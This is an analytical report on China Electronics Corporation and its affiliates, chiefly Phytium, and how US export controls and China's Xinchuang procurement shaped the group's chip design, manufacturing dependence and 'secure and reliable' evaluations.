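# China Electronics Corporation in Western Assessments of Chinese Computing Self-Sufficiency and Export Controls

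## What China Electronics Corporation is and why analysts watch it

China Electronics Corporation (CEC) is a state-owned electronics and information technology group founded in 1989. Companies in and around the group design processors, develop an operating system, build computers, sell chip design software and run cloud services. Chinese government offices, and increasingly state-linked industries, buy such products in place of foreign ones under a programme called Xinchuang.

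This makes CEC a convenient test case for China's progress towards computing without foreign suppliers and for the effects of US export controls. Consultancies, journalists and think tanks such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have used the group's companies as evidence on both. Most of this Western work concerns the affiliates, above all Phytium, a processor designer in Tianjin, rather than the parent group. Conclusions about CEC therefore often have to rely on findings about Phytium.

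### Origins, ownership and leadership

CEC grew out of the government's electronics administration. A Federation of American Scientists profile, FAS's *China Electronics Corporation [CEC]* (1998), places it under the Ministry of Electronics Industry. Its owner today is the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which holds the central government's shares in its companies.

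The Communist Party chooses the group's leaders. On July 24, 2026, an official of the Party's Central Organisation Department announced that Li Jun would become general manager, according to C114通信网's *李峻任中国电子信息产业集团董事、总经理、党组副书记* (2026). Li Jun had run CEC's planning and technology department before he moved to China Telecom in 2022 and to the state space contractor China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation in 2025. The post had been vacant for about a year, since Li Ligong left it to become chairman in 2025, according to 康's *著名央企中国电子集团新来了总经理 一宣布令业界恍然大悟！* (2026).

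The group's size is harder to establish. The commonly cited revenue figure, 216 billion yuan, is for 2017. It gives the order of magnitude but is too old to compare with any company's results today.

### Affiliates, stakes and control

Five businesses matter to the debate about self-sufficiency. Phytium designs central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a computer's operating system and programs. Kylin supplies an operating system built on Linux. China Great Wall makes computers and servers, Empyrean sells software that engineers use to design chips, and a cloud business rents out computing power.

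Writers often call all five "subsidiaries" of CEC. Strictly, a subsidiary is a company that its parent controls, usually through more than half of the votes. A parent with less than half can still have control if the other shares are spread among many holders or if it can appoint most of the board, but a large minority stake does not always bring control. Control can also pass through a chain of companies. If a parent holds 40% of one company, which holds 30% of a second, the parent's economic interest in the second is only 12% (0.4 × 0.3), but it may still control the second company if it controls the first and the first controls the second.

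Public records often show looser ties between CEC and its affiliates than the word "subsidiary" implies. Phytium says in its company profile that it was founded jointly in 2014 by CEC, the government of Tianjin's Binhai New Area and the Tianjin Advanced Technology Research Institute, but it does not give their shareholdings. CEC's role as a joint founder does not by itself establish that it controls Phytium now.

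CEC's tie to Great Wall shows in the career of its new general manager, Li Jun. While he worked at CEC headquarters, he also sat on the boards of Great Wall, Huada Semiconductor, the display maker TPV and the chip manufacturer Shanghai Huahong, according to C114通信网. A board seat brings influence, but minority shareholders get board seats too. Great Wall and Empyrean both trade on the Shenzhen stock exchange, so outside investors own part of each. For Kylin and the cloud business, being part of the CEC family likewise doesn't establish how large CEC's stake is. "Affiliate" is the safer word for all five unless a current shareholder register supports something stronger. Some US restrictions depend on the size of the ownership stake.

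### CEC and CETC

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) is a different company. The Chinese government set it up in 2002, and it builds radars, military communications equipment and other defence electronics. The two are easy to mix up because their English names are nearly the same, SASAC owns both, and their revenues have been close. CETC's revenue was 220 billion yuan in 2018.

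Old reference pages add to the confusion between CEC and CETC. The FAS profile describes CEC as a developer of radars and tracking stations. It lists Institute 14 in Nanjing, with 5,500 employees, among CEC's main enterprises, along with institutes in Chengdu, Tianjin and Shijiazhuang. The Pentagon's current list of Chinese military companies, in its *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), places a 14th Research Institute under CETC. The profile may have been correct when it appeared, since FAS last updated it in June 1998, almost four years before CETC existed. A numbered institute does not always belong to CETC, as the Pentagon list also includes a "6th Research Institute of CEC".

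An analyst who treats CEC and CETC as one group wrongly attributes CETC's radar business and deep military ties to CEC, which makes Phytium look like the in-house chip designer of a weapons-electronics contractor. The analyst also credits CETC with office computers and operating systems that it did not produce, and may misread which companies are subject to US export restrictions. The US Commerce Department has placed a number of CETC institutes and subsidiaries under export restrictions since August 2020, but those entries do not cover CEC.

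The Department of Defense itself distinguishes CEC from CETC. It lists CEC on one ground, that SASAC directly owns and controls it. For CETC it adds ties to the industry ministry, the defence-industry regulator and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and it classes the company as a contributor to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of drawing on civilian industry for defence. CEC's entry is therefore poor evidence of a military role. China Three Gorges Corporation, a hydropower company, is listed on the same ground. However, the entry does not rule out military business, since one ground is enough for a listing.

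### How a chip gets made

A claim that a chip is "Chinese" can refer to any of several steps, and CEC's affiliates are active in only some of them.

The first choice is the instruction set, the fixed set of basic commands that a processor can carry out. Programs must be translated into those commands to run, so software has to be adapted when the instruction set changes. Phytium uses the instruction set of Arm, a British company that licenses it to chip designers around the world. Phytium says that by the end of June 2025 it had adapted, or was adapting, more than 72,000 types of software to its chips.

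Engineers then design the processor, deciding how its parts will work together and turning that plan into a detailed layout of transistors and wiring. A modern chip has billions of transistors, too many to place by hand, so designers depend on specialised software, known as electronic design automation, to draw, simulate and check the layout. American suppliers have long led the field, and Empyrean is a Chinese competitor.

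In the next step, fabrication, a foundry builds the layout onto a silicon wafer layer by layer, using light to print patterns and chemicals to etch them. Foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, make chips to other firms' designs. Finally, a packaging company cuts up the wafer, mounts each chip in a casing with electrical connections, and tests it. Phytium is a design company, so even if all its engineers were Chinese, it could still depend on a foreign instruction set, foreign design software and a foreign foundry.

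The kind of chip matters as much as its origin. A CPU has relatively few complex cores, which can switch quickly between tasks and follow programs full of branches and exceptions. An AI accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), devotes most of its area to simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. Neural networks suit accelerators because they consist largely of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, 1,000 for each of the million entries in the result, and a chip with enough arithmetic units can do huge numbers of them at once.

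An AI data centre needs both CPUs and accelerators, since CPUs manage the machines and supply the accelerators with data. But a good CPU cannot replace an accelerator, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the other. Product names do not always show which type a chip is. Phytium, for example, describes its business as general-purpose processors and AI processors, but lists an "XPU" series among its CPU products.

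### The US lists and what each one does

The US government has put CEC or its affiliates on several lists, which have quite different effects. On August 28, 2020, the Pentagon added CEC to its list of "Communist Chinese military companies" under Section 1237 of a 1998 defence law. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that Section 1237 authorised the president to use emergency economic powers against such companies. President Trump used those powers on November 12, 2020 to bar US persons from dealing in the publicly traded securities of companies on the list, including CEC.

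Neither measure is still in force in its original form. The Wisconsin Project's *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment* recounts that President Biden reissued the investment ban in June 2021 and tied it to a new Treasury Department list with its own criteria. The Pentagon withdrew the Section 1237 list that same month. Whether an American may trade the shares of a CEC company now depends on the Treasury list, not on CEC's 2020 listing.

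The Pentagon's current list is based on Section 1260H of a later defence law. The June 2026 version includes CEC and four subsidiaries: the China Information Security Research Institute, IRICO Group, Shenzhen CEC Blue Ocean Holdings and the 6th Research Institute. It does not name Phytium, Kylin, Great Wall or Empyrean. The legal test has also become broader. In 2021, according to the Wisconsin Project, a company needed a link to the PLA or its command, or a role in military-civil fusion. The amended law also covers companies owned by SASAC, and this ownership is the only ground the Pentagon gives for listing CEC.

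WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains that a 1260H listing, which for years did little beyond damaging a company's reputation, now restricts Pentagon procurement. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend procurement contracts with a listed company or any company it controls. From June 30, 2027, the Pentagon also may not buy goods or services that include those companies' products, with an exception for components. The first ban can therefore reach an unlisted company. It applies to Great Wall if CEC controls it, but not if CEC merely holds shares in it. The listing does not restrict exports to CEC or trigger the Treasury's investment ban. Congress has separately asked the president to report on whether any 1260H companies qualify for the Treasury list.

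Export restrictions come from the Commerce Department's Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company goods, software or technology under US jurisdiction. Commerce added Phytium in 2021, but that listing does not extend to CEC, Kylin or Empyrean. CEC's place on the Pentagon list does not put it on the Entity List either.

In September 2025 Commerce tried to close a gap in this system with the 50% Affiliates Rule, as DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) calls it. The rule extends export restrictions to companies in which certain listed entities own at least half. If a company on the Entity List owned 60% of one firm and 30% of another, the rule would automatically cover the first but not the second, even if the listed company controlled both in practice. The Pentagon's contract ban is based on control as well as ownership, so an affiliate can be subject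 to one restriction but not the other.

Commerce suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then, a company does not come under Entity List restrictions merely because a listed company owns most of it. Even if the rule returns, CEC's stakes would matter under it only if CEC itself were on one of the lists the rule covers, which do not include the 1260H list.

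A foundry in Taiwan can make a processor for a Chinese chip designer without the chip ever passing through the United States, so an Entity List entry that covered only goods shipped from the United States would have limited effect. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of US technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The rule also sets conditions on the type of chip, its destination or the customer. Many chips can meet the technology requirement because advanced foundries rely heavily on American tools, so whether a particular order needs a licence depends on the other conditions. An ordinary Entity List entry does not by itself bring every foreign-made chip within the rule.

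Commerce has since placed more of the burden on the foundries. For certain advanced chips, they must presume that an order from a designer without US approval is for a controlled computing chip. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

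## Domestic design and foreign manufacture: the case of Phytium

Phytium designs its own processors, but in early 2021 it depended on foreign companies for most of the other steps in making them. The US government put it on the Entity List in April 2021. Its subsequent loss of foreign suppliers is the best-documented case of this happening to a CEC affiliate.

### What makes a chip domestic

Here, a step in chip production is domestic if no foreign company or government can halt it. People also call a chip domestic because its designers, factory or owners are in the country, but for judging self-sufficiency it is more useful to ask who supplies each step and who could cut off that supply.

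| Step | Phytium's supplier in early 2021 | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Arm, then owned by Japan's SoftBank | Arm, the British government and, for any American technology involved, the US government |
| Processor design | Phytium's own engineers | No foreign party |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence, both American | The two companies and the US government |
| Final design stage and dealings with the foundry | Alchip, a design services company in Taipei | Alchip, Taiwan's government and, where its rules apply, the US government |
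| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan | TSMC, Taiwan's government and, where its rules apply, the US government |

Only one of the five steps was domestic, which was normal for an advanced Chinese processor. In The China Project's *Alibaba's silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo similarly described a server chip from the e-commerce company Alibaba. The design was Chinese and world class, but almost all of its core elements came from abroad, and no factory in China could have made the chip.

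Counting steps is a crude measure, because some cut-offs hurt much sooner than others. A company that already has an Arm licence can usually keep making the chips it covers, though it may lose access to later versions. Design software keeps working until its licence expires. If a foundry refuses new orders, the supply of chips runs out within months, and moving to another foundry means redoing much of the physical layout for its process.

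### The Washington Post investigation

In the *Washington Post* investigation *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology*, Nakashima and Shih (2021) traced Phytium's processors to a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center in Sichuan province. A PLA major general runs the centre, which studies hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound). Designers of hypersonic missiles have to examine hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag, and they simulate most of these on computers because testing them all physically would cost too much.

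There is good evidence that the military research centre used Phytium chips. Its scientists published papers in 2018 and 2019 that described the supercomputer and named Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series as the chips used for their calculations. The papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons. To link the chips to those weapons, the reporters relied on former US officials and on American and Australian researchers, many of them anonymous. The investigation therefore had less direct evidence of what the chips calculated, though a centre so heavily involved in hypersonics very likely used its supercomputer for that work.

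Nakashima and Shih also reported that business registration records listed Phytium's founders as CEC, the Tianjin city government and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, a laboratory run by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Phytium's company profile names a Tianjin research institute as the third founder and does not mention the supercomputing centre. Eric Lee, a researcher at the Project 2049 Institute, a think tank in Virginia, told the reporters that Phytium's executives were mostly former officers from the same university. The registration records and Lee's account are better evidence of a military connection than the Pentagon's listing of CEC, which rests on state ownership alone.

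According to the *Taipei Times*, TSMC replied that it had strict export controls and knew of no chip it had made for a military user. Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said that to the best of her ministry's knowledge none of the products had a military end use. Alchip's chief financial officer, Daniel Wang, told the *Post* that Phytium had signed an agreement that its chips were not for military use.

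These statements are consistent with the investigation, since each describes what the speaker knew or what Phytium had promised. A foundry receives a chip layout and an order, neither of which shows who will buy a computer containing the chip. TSMC received Phytium's through Alchip. Ou Si-fu, a fellow at a think tank co-founded by Taiwan's defence ministry, told the Taipei Times that the use of Taiwanese chips in Chinese military equipment would be "hard to trace". He thought any effective restriction would have to come from Washington, because Taiwanese companies did not want to give up the business.

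### How the Entity Listing reached Taiwan

The Commerce Department added Phytium and six Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List on April 8, 2021, in the same week as the investigation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) cited their purchases of American items for activities that supported China's military, its modernisation or its weapons of mass destruction programmes. Exporters needed a licence to supply them with any item subject to US export rules, and the bureau would review applications with a presumption of denial.

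The Entity List entry directly affected Synopsys and Cadence, which would need licences to supply Phytium with new software. TSMC's position was less clear, because an entry covers only goods under US jurisdiction. A chip made in Taiwan can come under that jurisdiction if more than a quarter of its value consists of controlled American content. The American machines used to make the chip do not count as content. The US government can restrict a chip because of those machines only under the foreign direct product rule, which it had applied to the telecoms company Huawei but not to Phytium.

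Caixin's *U.S. Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Trade Blacklist* (2021) pointed out this difference the day after the listing. It cited a person familiar with the matter, who had told Bloomberg that Phytium could still buy from TSMC.

Alchip nevertheless put all its production for Phytium on hold within a week, the Taipei Times reported. Phytium had been its biggest customer, accounting for about 39% of its 2020 revenue, and Alchip warned that the halt could cut its 2021 revenue by as much as 25%. Its shares lost 28% in four trading days. They fell another 9.9% the next day, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says its chip firms will adhere to new U.S. rules* (2021), while Alchip gathered documents so that its American lawyers could determine whether US export rules covered the products.

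Feng and Pan reported in *US-China tech war*, an article in the *South China Morning Post*, that TSMC had also suspended new orders from Phytium but would complete those already placed. They cited one unnamed person, and TSMC told Reuters that it could not confirm this. Even the completed orders may not have reached Phytium quickly, because Alchip, which dealt with TSMC on Phytium's behalf, had halted its own shipments.

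Six months later, Triolo argued in The China Project that TSMC had not been legally required to stop, since the foreign direct product rule did not cover Phytium. He thought the company stopped because of how it would look to make chips that might help design weapons for use against Taiwan.

Alchip's statements to investors support him on the law. According to Alchip Technologies' *Earnings Call Transcript* for the second quarter, by the middle of 2021 an American lawyer had advised the company in a memo that Phytium's products were not subject to US export rules. Alchip had never stopped design work for Phytium and was still booking revenue from that work, but it was waiting to hear whether its "major supplier" would agree to make prototypes. In the autumn it told investors that all parties had agreed not to disclose further details.

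A year after the listing, Alchip was still waiting to resume sales. Alchip Technologies' *Earnings Call Transcript* for the first quarter of 2022 quotes its chief financial officer as saying that "TSMC is the key". A lawyer's memo for a company that wants to resume sales has less authority than a government ruling, and Alchip was still seeking an official classification of the products. Even so, Alchip's own legal doubts seem unlikely to explain the whole delay.

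Triolo's account of TSMC's motives is less certain, since TSMC never explained its decision. Refusing Phytium also cost TSMC little revenue. Chips were scarce worldwide in 2021, and Alchip described capacity for the most advanced processes as tight, so TSMC could probably replace Phytium's orders with those of other customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) later closed the legal gap by extending the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including all seven from April 2021. The change took effect on October 21, 2022. For the first 18 months, Phytium's loss of TSMC depended largely on a company's choice, as the 2021 listing did not legally ban TSMC's production.

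### Did the listing work?

The listing seems to have separated Phytium from the world's leading foundry for at least a year. Alchip's revenue from Phytium was "very minor" in the second quarter of 2021, and in early 2022 the company expected no significant production revenue that year from any single Chinese customer.

The listing did much less to separate Chinese chip designers in general from TSMC. Alchip's revenue rose 55% in 2021 to a record $372 million, as Alchip Technologies (2022) reported. China still provided 64% of its revenue in the second quarter, the first full quarter or nearly so without Phytium. One other Chinese customer, which bought 7-nanometre chips for high-performance computing, accounted for more than 30%. (Names such as "7-nanometre" refer to generations of manufacturing process, and a lower number generally means more transistors in the same area.)

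By April 2022 Alchip Technologies was also discussing three or four new Chinese projects for 5-nanometre processors. Its chief executive, Johnny Shen, said their core teams came from companies including Huawei's chip arm, Alibaba and Phytium, and were after the markets Huawei and Phytium had served. An Entity List entry names a company, but its engineers can join or found another that isn't listed. In this case some seem to have gone back to Alchip, the Taipei design house, as customers.

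Phytium also kept selling processors after the listing, and reported sales of more than 10 million by December 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker Phytium sells over 10 million homegrown CPUs*. Caixin reports that the company delivered 200,000 processors in 2019 and 1.5 million in 2020. If the 10 million is a running total and sales before 2019 were small, Phytium sold about 8.3 million from 2021 to 2024, or roughly 2 million a year, which is more than it delivered in the year before the listing.

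This shows that the listing did not destroy Phytium's business, but not that Phytium replaced what it had lost. The total covers everything from cloud servers to office terminals, with no breakdown by model, manufacturer or process, so a simple desktop chip counts as much as a 64-core server processor. State purchasing provides most of the demand, and a government office that has to buy Chinese chips may accept slower ones. Tom's Hardware also cites new products, including the FTC870, as a sign of progress. The FTC870 is a design for a processor core, one component of a chip, and a company can announce such a design without a factory to make it.

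Who made the chips after 2021 matters more than how many Phytium sold. Most are unlikely to have come from old stock, because 8.3 million processors would be more than five years of shipments at the 2020 rate. If Alchip's lawyer was right, TSMC could have resumed production without a licence until October 2022, but production had not resumed by April of that year, which leaves about six months when it could have done so.

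A Chinese foundry with an older process is a more plausible source for most of the later chips. When an investor asked whether Phytium could find another supplier, Alchip Technologies' Shen called it "almost impossible" unless Phytium moved to less advanced technology at other foundries. Triolo put the limit of SMIC, China's leading foundry, at about 10 to 14 nanometres in late 2021. If so, the listing hurt Phytium's chip performance and schedule more than its sales volume, and may have moved more of its production to China. This is an inference from what TSMC and Alchip could no longer do, because the sales figure does not show where the chips were made.

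### The 7-nanometre stockpile

One explanation for Phytium's survival is that it had a reserve of advanced chips. The South China Morning Post article on TSMC's refusal said that Phytium would have to supply its server products from an existing stockpile of 7-nanometre chips, which Chinese manufacturers could not yet make in bulk. The article gave no source for the stockpile and no figure for its size.

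The claim that Phytium stockpiled 7-nanometre chips is probably wrong, so it is not a sound explanation for the later sales. When an analyst asked about 7-nanometre work in mid-2021, Alchip Technologies replied that Phytium's design was still in progress and a few months from its planned tape-out, when a designer sends a finished layout to the foundry. A company cannot stockpile a chip before tape-out. Phytium could in principle have had a different 7-nanometre chip made through another company, but Alchip handled the final stage of its designs and its dealings with TSMC. Phytium may well have held a stock of older chips.

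### The exascale supercomputers

In late 2021, press reports about two Chinese supercomputers seemed to offer more striking evidence that US restrictions had failed. Both had reportedly passed one exaflop, a billion billion calculations per second, before any American machine had officially done so. One used Sunway processors, and the other, Tianhe-3, used Phytium processors with an accelerator for matrix arithmetic. The Sunway machine reportedly sustained 1.05 exaflops on LINPACK, the standard test for ranking supercomputers, which measures how fast they solve a large system of linear equations.

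The reports relied on one anonymous source, and the operators had not submitted the results to the public ranking. Even if every figure is right, the results are weak evidence of the listing's effect, because the tests took place in March 2021, a month before it. Phytium could still buy from TSMC when the builders of Tianhe-3 acquired their chips.

The reports called both designs "native", referring to their architecture. Nakashima and Shih, citing Chinese state media, wrote that Tianhe-3 ran on Phytium's 2000 series, and they described TSMC as the maker of Phytium's processors. If the finished machine used those chips, it was designed in China but depended on a Taiwanese factory. It would then be evidence of what Phytium could do with foreign manufacturing, and an analyst would need a later machine to judge how the company managed without that help.

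Supercomputers are also hard to restrict with this kind of control because they need so few chips. Sunway TaihuLight, once the world's fastest computer, has a little over 40,000 processors, equal to less than 3% of the 1.5 million that Phytium delivered in 2020. TaihuLight uses different chips, and a Phytium machine might need more. Even so, a modest stock of ordinary server processors could supply a military laboratory, the customer that most worried Washington, long after the foundry stopped taking orders.

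### Empyrean and the design software

Phytium's reliance on Synopsys and Cadence raises the question of whether Empyrean, the CEC affiliate that sells design software, could replace them. A processor designer needs a chain of programs to translate code describing the chip's behaviour into a network of logic gates, place the gates and route the wires between them, and check that signals arrive on time.

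Empyrean has been strongest in tools for display panels and analogue circuits (those that handle continuous signals such as voltages or sound), and it sells complete sets for both. For digital chips, including processors, it has traditionally covered only some of the design steps. A high percentage of coverage can be misleading, because a designer with Chinese tools for nine steps out of ten still needs an American supplier for the tenth. The tools must also work with accurate data about the foundry's process.

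In 2021 Chinese designers had hardly begun to switch from American design software. Stewart Randall, a consultant in Shanghai who sells such software to leading Chinese chipmakers, told Nakashima and Shih that every Chinese chip design company he had met in a decade used Synopsys, Cadence or both.

But American control over this software was imperfect. Kharon, a research company that investigates sanctions risks, found that Chinese military-linked organisations, including two subsidiaries of the defence electronics group CETC, were still buying American design tools in June 2021, two months after Phytium's listing. Some bought from approved resellers and others through offshore shell companies. Software is easier to pass on than a foundry's output, so buyers may still obtain it after a legal ban. Alchip, which was not on the Entity List, also continued to do the final stage of Phytium's design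 work.

The Commerce Department put Empyrean on the Entity List in December 2024. Empyrean keeps the tools it has already developed and can still sell its products to Chinese companies, but the listing will probably make those tools harder to improve. Developers of design software need detailed information from foundries about each new process, and Empyrean may find it harder to get this from foundries whose data includes American technology. That would push it towards Chinese foundries and their older processes.

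US policy has given Empyrean's potential customers a reason to switch. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told the main American suppliers that they needed licences to sell chip design software to China, then dropped the requirement in early July. For those few weeks, even Chinese designers on no US list faced the kind of restriction Phytium had faced since 2021. A designer that expects this to happen again has reason to buy a Chinese tool even if it is worse, and Empyrean can use that revenue to develop tools for the design steps it does not yet cover.

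## Secure computing and what purchasing figures measure

Chinese state bodies buy most of Phytium's processors, and the official reason for preferring them to Intel's is security. Security can mean three things here. A computer may resist attack because its hardware and software have few flaws that intruders can exploit. It may be free of foreign back doors, which are hidden ways in that a manufacturer deliberately leaves for itself or its government. Or its owner may have a supply of new machines, parts and updates that no foreigner can cut off.

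In *基于PKS体系的网络安全主机解决方案*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2021), engineers at a Beijing technology company, listed back doors, vulnerabilities and interrupted supply as the "fatal" risks of network security equipment that runs on foreign processors and operating systems. Official Chinese usage tends to blur the distinction between these risks. The word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, as CSET's translators note in their version of the *2025-2026 Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing* (2025). MIIT, the Chinese industry ministry that issued the plan, also uses the word there for supply chains. An official who calls a chip secure may therefore mean only that China can keep getting it.

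A product can be designed in China, secure against attack, or available despite export bans without having all three qualities. Chinese engineers can design a processor with no foreign help and still make mistakes that let an attacker in. An Intel processor with no back door will keep working after an export ban, but its owner may be unable to buy another. A computer free of foreign back doors could still have a Chinese one.

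### Phytium, Kylin and built-in security

CEC offers a system it calls PKS, for Phytium, Kylin and security. According to *数字CEC*, a set of slides by 唐, a CEC manager, the Phytium chip has a "trusted" core beside its general-purpose ones, and part of the memory forms a secure zone. The firmware (the program that starts the computer) and the Kylin operating system carry further controls. The slides, which seem to date from 2019 or 2020, also list Phytium among the companies in which CEC holds a minority stake, so CEC apparently did not control the company that designed the system's processor.

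The security part relies heavily on a technique called trusted computing. When the machine starts, a small component fixed in the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the firmware and compares it with a stored value. If the two match, the firmware runs and checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system then checks the applications. Changing a single character of the code changes its fingerprint, so an attacker cannot easily slip in altered software. But the check only establishes that the software is the approved version, so it does not catch programming mistakes or back doors that the developer left in the approved code.

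CEC's companies intend PKS to provide more than this protection against tampering. *基于自主安全的算力基础设施总体架构设计* (Yang, He and Ruan, 2024), a design for computing centres by engineers at two CEC affiliates, combines trusted computing with Chinese-controlled chips and software and compliance with China's graded cybersecurity rules. On paper, PKS therefore addresses attacks, back doors and supply together.

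Outsiders have tested the system's resistance to attack only in part. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists two serious Kylin flaws from 2023, each rated 7.8 out of 10 for severity. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-1164* (2023) describes a flaw in the program that activates the operating system, and INCIBE's *CVE-2023-3096* (2023) describes one in a component for software settings. An attacker needed access to the machine to exploit either flaw, but the methods were public. Upgrades fix both, although the developer did not respond when told early about the second.

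The two flaws are a reason for caution about the developer's own claims, but they do not make Kylin less secure than Windows, in which researchers find far more flaws every year, partly because far more of them are looking. Fan (2020) reports in *CEC launches self-developed OS Kylin V10* that when CEC launched the system, Kong Jinzhu, the executive president of Kylin Software, said its security was the best in the country. Lu and colleagues compared a PKS machine with others and found that it met the requirements for network security products, but they measured functions and performance, and they had proposed the machine themselves.

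Back doors are harder to test for because their makers hide them, and there seems to be no published outside audit of Phytium's chips. Kylin is easier to inspect because anyone can read the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, though not necessarily everything that Kylin's developers have added to it. TechNode's *China releases Linux-based KylinOS V11 to strengthen the nation's OS ecosystem* (2025) reports that Kylin's version 11, released in August 2025, uses version 6.6 of the kernel.

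US export restrictions led Phytium to lose TSMC as its manufacturer, but Kylin's developers can keep using the Linux code they already have. The software half of PKS is therefore much safer from a foreign cut-off than the processor.

### How Xinchuang creates demand

In 2014 the Chinese government began encouraging its offices to install domestic computers, processors, operating systems and office software, according to FutureLogic's *China Tech Decoupled* (2021). The name Xinchuang came in 2016, when dozens of companies, universities and research centres set up a working committee for the industry. The committee's mission statement covered standards, orderly competition and resource sharing, and did not mention self-reliance.

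FutureLogic describes a three-phase plan. Government and Communist Party offices buy domestic products first, followed by state-owned sectors such as telecoms, rail, electricity and health care, and then consumers. The market in the second phase is four to five times as large as in the first. The order makes sense for suppliers with weaker products, since the state can tell its own offices what to buy but would find it much harder to dictate to consumers.

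The government steers these purchases towards products labelled "secure and reliable" (translated in some reports as "safe and reliable"). The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and a second state centre, which handles assessments related to secrecy, award the label. They judge products and their developers on core technologies, security safeguards and long-term sustainability, according to MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026). The evaluation covers design, manufacturing, supply and maintenance.

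Products that pass receive one of three levels. Tao (2026), in *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位*, explains that for Level III, the highest, evaluators examine whether the key stages of design, development and production took place in China, whether supply can continue, and whether the developer has disclosed known risks. A single grade thus combines protection against attack with continuity of supply, so a buyer cannot tell from it how a product did on either. Tao adds that the grade does not measure performance.

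In October 2026, Huawei's Kunpeng 950 and two chips from Loongson, a Chinese company with its own instruction set, became the first general-purpose processors to reach Level III. Tao names no Phytium processor in that round, but this is only weak evidence of a problem, since Phytium may not have submitted one. One of the four Level II processors came from a company in CETC, not CEC.

In March 2024, McMorrow, Liu and Liu reported in the *Financial Times* article *Beijing blocks use of Intel and AMD chips in government computers* that new purchasing guidelines would phase American processors out of government PCs and servers. The guidelines also favoured domestic software over Windows and foreign databases, and a parallel effort was under way in state-owned enterprises. Silicon UK's *China bans Intel, AMD chips, Windows OS from government computers* reported that government and Party bodies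 above township level had to require "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems when they bought computers.

The evaluation centre had published its first list on December 26, 2023, with 18 processors, all from Chinese companies and some from Phytium. Lim (2024), in *Beijing reportedly doesn't want Intel, AMD or Microsoft on its government computers*, noted that a foreign company would have to hand over complete research documentation and code to be listed. Few chip companies would accept that condition, so the absence of Intel and AMD does not show that their products failed a security test. The Chinese companies on the list could still use some foreign technology. Silicon UK reported that they used several instruction sets, including Intel's x86 and Arm's.

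Headlines about a "ban" also made the change sound more sudden than it was. The guidelines apply to purchases, so an office can keep its Intel computers until it replaces them. China accounted for just over a quarter of Intel's sales in 2023 and 15% of AMD's, but those shares include private customers, whom the guidelines do not cover.

A draft government purchasing standard for operating systems from August 2023 would leave much of the checking to the buyer. Bidders would normally need only to promise to meet the requirements, without providing test reports. The buyer would check the product on delivery and could commission tests if necessary. The draft also required operating systems to support five families of processor. This requirement suits Kylin, which can then sell its system to an office regardless of which approved chip the office picks, but it gives Phytium no advantage over its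 rivals.

In 2026 the evaluation expanded to AI processors. The two centres announced on May 26 that nine chips from seven makers, including Huawei and Alibaba, had passed at Level I. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li, 2026) gives the full list, which does not include Phytium. The approvals last three years. According to DIGITIMES (2026), this was the centres' second announcement of results that year.

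Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* distinguishes this evaluation from the Xinchuang procurement list, to which the government had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon in December 2025. The government did not publish the December list, and only some agencies and state-owned enterprises received it, according to TrendForce. Cambricon's processors were on that list but not among the nine chips in May. An anonymous source told the *South China Morning Post* that companies choose whether to submit their products, so Cambricon may not have applied. An analyst who treats the two lists as one could mistake its absence in May for a failed test.

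### CEC's cloud and the alliance with Huawei

CEC had already built a business on this demand. It launched its cloud service in Wuhan in September 2020, with Phytium hardware and the Kylin operating system, according to Caixin's *As Washington Restricts Tech, State-Owned Giant Gets Into Cloud Computing* (2020). The cloud unit said it had orders from 40 cities. A source at a Chinese chip company told Caixin that most Chinese cloud services ran on Intel's architecture and could be in trouble if Washington banned Intel from supplying them. The source acknowledged that the domestic components were slower.

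Caixin described the service as exclusively domestic, but not everything CEC's cloud business later sold was. A 2022 brochure from the business (中国电子云, 2022) described a platform that mixed domestic chips with x86 ones. The contrast with "domestic" suggests that the x86 chips were Intel's or AMD's, although some Chinese companies also make x86 processors. The business also said that its platform for PKS had passed a government security assessment with entirely domestic hardware and software. Both statements can be true, since a customer with sensitive data can rent the domestic machines while others use the x86 ones.

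By then the cloud business had more than 400 customers, and CEC as a whole reported revenue of 271 billion yuan for 2021. The customer count is poor evidence of Phytium's adoption because it does not show how many customers used Phytium chips.

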